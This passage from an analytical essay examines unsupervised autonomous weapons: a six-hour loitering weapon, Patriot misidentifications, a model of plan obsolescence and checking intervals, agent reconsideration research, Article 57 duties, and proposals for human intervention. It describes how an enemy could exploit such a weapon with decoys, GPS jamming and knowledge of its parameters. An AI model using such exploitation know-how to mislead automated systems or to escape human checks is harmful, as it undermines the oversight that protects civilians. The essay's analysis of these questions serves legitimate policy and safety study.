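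On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reported that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The operators had learned to trust the software, which might have made sense in the war they had trained for.

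A weapon may be able to detect some of these conditions, and it could hold its fire if its readings look unlike anything in its test data. But the software that misread the Tornado detected nothing unusual, because the aircraft fitted one of its categories.

### An enemy learns the parameters

Smoke may drift across the square by chance, but an enemy may well try to mislead the weapon deliberately. In August 2022, Ukrainian officials told *The Washington Post* that wooden replicas of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. People had chosen those targets, apparently from drone pictures. A weapon that recognises vehicles by their shape could make the same mistake, and nobody would be there to become suspicious. The commander allowed four attacks, so four wooden howitzers could use them all up before a real one arrived.

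The enemy has other ways to exploit her limits. He can keep his guns 100 metres outside the square, or bring them in at five past twelve. If he interferes with satellite navigation, the weapon may put the square in the wrong place. The ICRC argues that such interference makes these weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Interference also undermines the commander's arithmetic for the harvesters, which assumed that mistakes happen by chance, because an enemy will look for the conditions in which mistakes are most likely and create them.

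In the worst case, the enemy commander uses the weapon for his own ends. Suppose he knows what type of target it attacks and when it operates, and that it reliably finds any gun in the open. The weapon will then attack beside the barn occupied by the family if he orders his men to park a howitzer there, and won't if he doesn't. He therefore passes Himmelreich's test of control for this particular attack, which the commander who deployed the weapon has never passed. He would be committing a war crime by using the family as a shield, and most of the blame would be his. But she has lost some control, and part of it has passed to him. Keeping the parameters secret and varying them between missions would make this harder.

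### How quickly a plan goes out of date

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate what happens as a plan ages. Suppose the plan's assumptions fail at a constant rate of g per hour. The probability that they all still hold t hours after launch is then e<sup>−gt</sup>. If g is 0.1, or one failure every ten hours on average, this probability falls as follows.

| Hours after launch | Chance that the assumptions still hold |
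|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 61% |
| 6 | 55% |
| 24 | 9% |

By the time the weapon finds the howitzer at eleven o'clock, there is already a 39 per cent chance that the commander's order is based on a false assumption.

A commander who could check the plan during the mission would have to decide how often. Let c be the loss from each check, which might include the risk to a scout and the guns that escape in the meantime. Let L be the loss for each hour the weapon operates on an outdated plan, and let g be the hourly rate at which the plan fails. Checking every T hours causes a loss of c/T per hour. A plan that fails between checks stays outdated for about T/2 hours on average before somebody notices, so the expected loss from outdated plans is about gLT/2 per hour. More frequent checks increase the first loss and reduce the second. Their total is smallest when the two are equal, at T = √(2c/(gL)).

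Engineers have used a formula of the same form since the 1970s to decide how often to save a long computation's progress in case the machine crashes.

Suppose each check causes a loss of 1 unit, each hour on an outdated plan causes a loss of 20, and the surroundings change at a rate g of 0.1 per hour. The best interval between checks is then one hour. Over six hours, the five checks after launch would add up to a loss of 5 units, and time spent on an outdated plan between checks would add about 6 more. Without any checks, the total loss would be about 30. If the surroundings changed four times as fast, the best interval would be half an hour. If the loss from an outdated plan were a hundred times as large, the best interval would be six minutes.

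By the same formula and with the same costs, she could reasonably leave the weapon alone for six hours if her assumptions failed only about once in 360 hours. That rate might be realistic for open ocean, but it is hard to believe for farmland near a town under attack.

The model simplifies a great deal. Refugees don't arrive at a constant rate, since one artillery barrage may send hundreds of them into the fields at once. A check may also miss some kinds of divergence. A scout could see a family enter a barn, but she wouldn't see a ceasefire and might not recognise a wooden gun. The largest difficulty is L, because it puts a family's death on the same scale as the trouble of sending a scout. Someone who rejects that comparison can still use the first half of the model, which only estimates how likely the plan is to be out of date.

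The US Navy faced a simpler version of this problem with the anti-ship Tomahawk, a missile it deployed in the 1980s. The missile could fly more than 450 kilometres at a little under 900 kilometres an hour, so a long flight took about half an hour. A warship moving at 30 knots can cover 28 kilometres in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of nearly 2,500 square kilometres when the missile arrived. The missile flew a search pattern to find it. Scharre reports that officers doubted whether the targeting information would still be good by then. The Navy withdrew the missile in the 1990s without using it in combat.

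The officer who fired the anti-ship missile would have had one ship in mind, as the commander who launched the slow missile had one bridge in mind. But the ship could move before the missile began to search, and the officer's decision would then have become a decision to attack whatever ship was there, which might have been a merchant vessel. Delay can thus turn an attack on a chosen target into an attack on a type of target.

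### Agents that seldom or often reopen their plans

Computer scientists have studied the related question of how often an artificial agent should reconsider what it is doing. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested simulated agents in a version of Tileworld, a grid on which an agent earns points by filling holes. Holes appear and vanish while the agent is working, at a rate the experimenters can change. "Cautious" agents reconsidered their plans at every clock tick, "bold" agents did so only after finishing their current plan, and a third group did so after a fixed number of ticks.

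Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because they wasted no time on thinking, but cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. Kinny and Georgeff also found that performance depended on how much information an agent had and how likely its actions were to have their intended effect.

Suppose a hole is 20 steps away, and each step and each round of planning takes one tick. A bold agent, which plans only once, arrives after 21 ticks, while a cautious agent, which plans before every step, needs 40. If holes last for thousands of ticks, the bold agent fills almost twice as many. But if the hole vanishes after five ticks, the bold agent keeps walking for another 16 to where the hole was, while the cautious agent notices at once.

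The six-hour weapon never reconsiders its order, so in that respect it is as bold as an agent can be. The experiments therefore support using it only where circumstances change slowly compared with the length of the mission. Even there, they understate the risk, because a Tileworld agent that keeps to a bad plan only loses points, whereas a weapon that does so can kill people.

In the more recent *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani criticises the idea of reconsidering at fixed intervals. He thinks that whether to reconsider should depend on what has changed. He prefers to call the bold agents stubborn, because never changing one's mind is not particularly bold. He starts from a design that Bratman published with David Israel and Martha Pollack in 1988, which builds Bratman's filter on options into an artificial agent. A "filter override" lets some of the excluded options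 through for proper consideration. Like the habits that Bratman recommends to people, this quick test has to take less effort than full deliberation, so it will sometimes be wrong.

In an early version of the test, the Tileworld agent reconsidered only if a new hole was worth more than its current target by a fixed margin. An agent heading for a hole worth 7 points would ignore one worth 2 but might stop to consider one worth 9. The test takes little computation, but it suits only tasks that consist of collecting points.

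Martijn Schut, Michael Wooldridge and a colleague proposed another test in 2004. Their agent divides its average distance from the squares on the board by the number of holes it estimates have appeared since it last deliberated. If the result is larger than the distance to its current target, it carries on. With an average distance of 12 and three new holes, the result is 4, so the agent would carry on to a target two steps away but reconsider one six steps away. Cariani objects that this leaves out a lot that matters, such as the value and distance of the new holes.

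His own proposal is that an agent should reconsider when some alternative is much better in at least one respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort. In Tileworld this might be the value of a hole or its distance. The agent doesn't have to work out first whether the alternative is better overall, because deliberation will determine that.

This seems a good general rule for a planner looking for better opportunities, but it would need some changes for a weapon. As it stands, the rule would make the weapon detect a second, closer howitzer, whereas the commander wants it to detect reasons not to attack the first. The weapon's designers could treat holding fire as an option that is always available, and have the weapon compare it with attacking on factors such as the number of people nearby. But a test that needs little computation might just count warm bodies near the howitzer, including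 its own crew, and so stop nearly every attack.

Cariani distinguishes reconsidering a plan from revising it. Once the filter lets an option through, his agent's deliberation module takes over, and it may decide to keep the old plan. But when the test gives its warning, the weapon over the square has nobody better qualified to pass the question to, so it can only attack or hold its fire. Holding fire is the better default given the harm a mistake would do, even though some guns would escape.

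### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Under the law of war, a change in circumstances can require commanders to cancel or suspend an attack. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a guide from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, lists this as the last of the duties under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians.

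That duty arises if it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't military or has special protection, or that the attack may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the ICRC regards the duty as binding on all states through custom. According to law-of-war guidance from Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, forces can't rely exclusively on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground.

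The article doesn't specify to whom the facts must become apparent. If a pilot sees children beside her target, the facts are clearly apparent to her. But nobody is watching the barn at eleven o'clock, so on a literal reading the duty to cancel might never arise for the six-hour weapon. A commander would then escape the duty by making sure that she couldn't learn anything, which can't be the rule's purpose.

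The moment the attack begins also matters. If it begins only when the weapon selects the howitzer, it lasts a few seconds and there is hardly time to cancel it. The ICRC argues that each attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because only humans can make the legal assessments and they have no chance to make them later. It compares this to the treaty rules on landmines, several of which apply from the moment somebody lays the mine. On this view, the attack on the howitzer began at six, before the howitzer had arrived, and the duty to cancel seems to have applied all morning, though nobody could carry it out. The ICRC's solution is to put most of the burden on the decision to launch, so the commander must be satisfied at six that every strike that might follow would be lawful.

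Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, takes the opposite view, arguing that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but doesn't require a human to perform it. He thinks a machine might one day do it as well as people or better, and that the law would then allow it. He adds that the states in the United Nations talks had never accepted that the law requires human involvement in selecting and attacking targets. The report their expert group adopted in September 2026 does call for human judgement and control, but it isn't binding, so it doesn't refute him.

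Jensen's reading would give the weapon itself the power to cancel the attack, although the state that used it would still be responsible for the result. The advantage of this reading is that it depends on whether somebody or something actually protects the family, which a purely formal human decision might not do. But it doesn't excuse this commander. Jensen's claim is about what future systems may be able to do, and the commander's weapon can't carry out the analysis because its computations don't include the people in the barn.

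Sari (2026) takes a third approach, arguing that people and machines select a target in several stages, progressively narrowing a pool of candidates. He thinks selection is never wholly automated, even with a genuinely autonomous weapon, and that lawyers should look at how the operator and the system share the work. He also breaks the duty to verify a target into separate elements, the first of which is gathering information. His account fits the example well, since the commander narrowed the pool to self-propelled artillery in one square and the weapon selected from that pool. It also makes the gap easier to see, because the commander gathered information about the farm buildings at six and neither she nor the weapon gathered any afterwards.

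The duty to choose weapons carefully may matter more here than the duty to cancel. If the commander had a weapon she could recall that would have stopped the guns about as well, her choice of one she couldn't recall would be hard to defend under Article 57. If jamming made recall impossible, she could say that no feasible alternative existed, but she would still have to show that the expected harm was acceptable without being able to cancel the attack. And if she learned about the family at ten, she would have to try to warn them, since the article also requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit it.

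### Amoroso and Tamburrini's demand for a human who can intervene

The Dutch government has argued that commanders can exercise meaningful human control over autonomous weapons at the planning stage. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this to some extent for known, fixed targets, but doubt that careful decisions at launch can ever be enough for targets that turn up during the mission. The conditions that justified the launch may change quickly, and the state would then owe civilians a duty of care but have no means of acting on it.

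They make a similar argument against Himmelreich. To know that she passes his test of control, the commander must be confident that the real battlefield resembles her picture of it in every way that matters. Her confidence should fall as the picture becomes less complete. If something unexpected then happens, she can plausibly claim that she couldn't have known, and it may again be impossible to hold anyone criminally responsible.

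Amoroso and Tamburrini want humans to play three roles. A human should act as a fail-safe who stops a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians. Somebody must be able to bear criminal responsibility if an attack by the weapon is unlawful. And people, who are moral agents, should make the decisions that affect human life. They adapt a scale by Noel Sharkey to specify how much human involvement this requires.

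| Level | What the human does | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | Carries it out |
| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets | Suggests the list |
| 3 | Approves each target before the attack | Selects the targets |
| 4 | Watches and can abort | Selects and attacks |
| 5 | Sets the goals at the start | Selects and attacks alone |

The proposed default would allow only the first two levels. States could agree on exceptions based on what a weapon does, where it operates and how it works. For example, a defensive system that only shoots down missiles might operate at level 4. An attack on a target that people had already chosen might proceed at level 3, with an operator whose whole job would be to confirm that nothing relevant had changed since.

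The six-hour weapon is at level 5, which Amoroso and Tamburrini consider incompatible with meaningful human control. They think limits set in advance could be enough, though, if they were so tight in space and time that one could reliably trace each targeting decision to a human. Their example is several missiles that are fired together at a specific line of enemy tanks and divide the tanks among themselves. The human has effectively selected the targets, even though she hasn't decided which missile will hit which tank. Limits of a hundred square kilometres and six hours are far too loose to meet this condition.

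They treat Britain's Brimstone missile as a borderline case. In one mode it searches for targets inside a box that an operator has drawn on the map. It can't loiter, so the operator needs to believe there are targets in the box when she fires. The original version worked only in this autonomous mode, which was still incompatible with the rules of engagement for Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that let a person select the target with a laser. This is evidence that at least one air force found limiting the search area insufficient in a war fought among civilians.

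The case for a human fail-safe is strongest when a person would recognise a change that the weapon would miss, such as the surrendering crew or the ceasefire. It is weaker when the human depends on the same faulty information as the machine. People were operating the Patriot batteries in 2003, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. ICRAC's essay acknowledges, as do Amoroso and Tamburrini, that people supervising such systems have often failed to order an abort, with deadly results. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite evidence that people trust machines too much, especially when their only role is to overrule decisions the machine has already made. They therefore want weapons to be able to explain their choices to operators, and operators to learn where the weapons go wrong.

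Recent accidents support this point. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an enemy missile, though both aviators survived. A few days later, Russian air defences firing at Ukrainian drones near Grozny damaged an Azerbaijani airliner, which crashed in Kazakhstan and killed 38 people. In both cases people could have held fire but did not recognise the aircraft in time.

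No public investigation from 2022 to 2026 seems to have established that an unsupervised weapon hit the wrong target because circumstances had changed. This is only weak evidence that such weapons are safe. According to the ICRC, humans still supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time, and most armed forces use the majority of them only where there are no civilians. If an unsupervised drone destroyed a barn in an area where communications were jammed, there might be no record of what it had detected, and the side that launched it might never learn that anyone had been inside.

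Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule would have saved the family, but it would also have left the guns free to shell the town if jamming made supervision impossible. The commander might compromise by having the weapon search the square, photograph any howitzer it found, and fly back out of the jammed area to send the picture to an officer, who would approve or refuse the attack. The howitzer might move before the weapon returned to attack. The picture would also be several minutes old, and a family could reach a barn in that time, though this is much less likely than in five hours.
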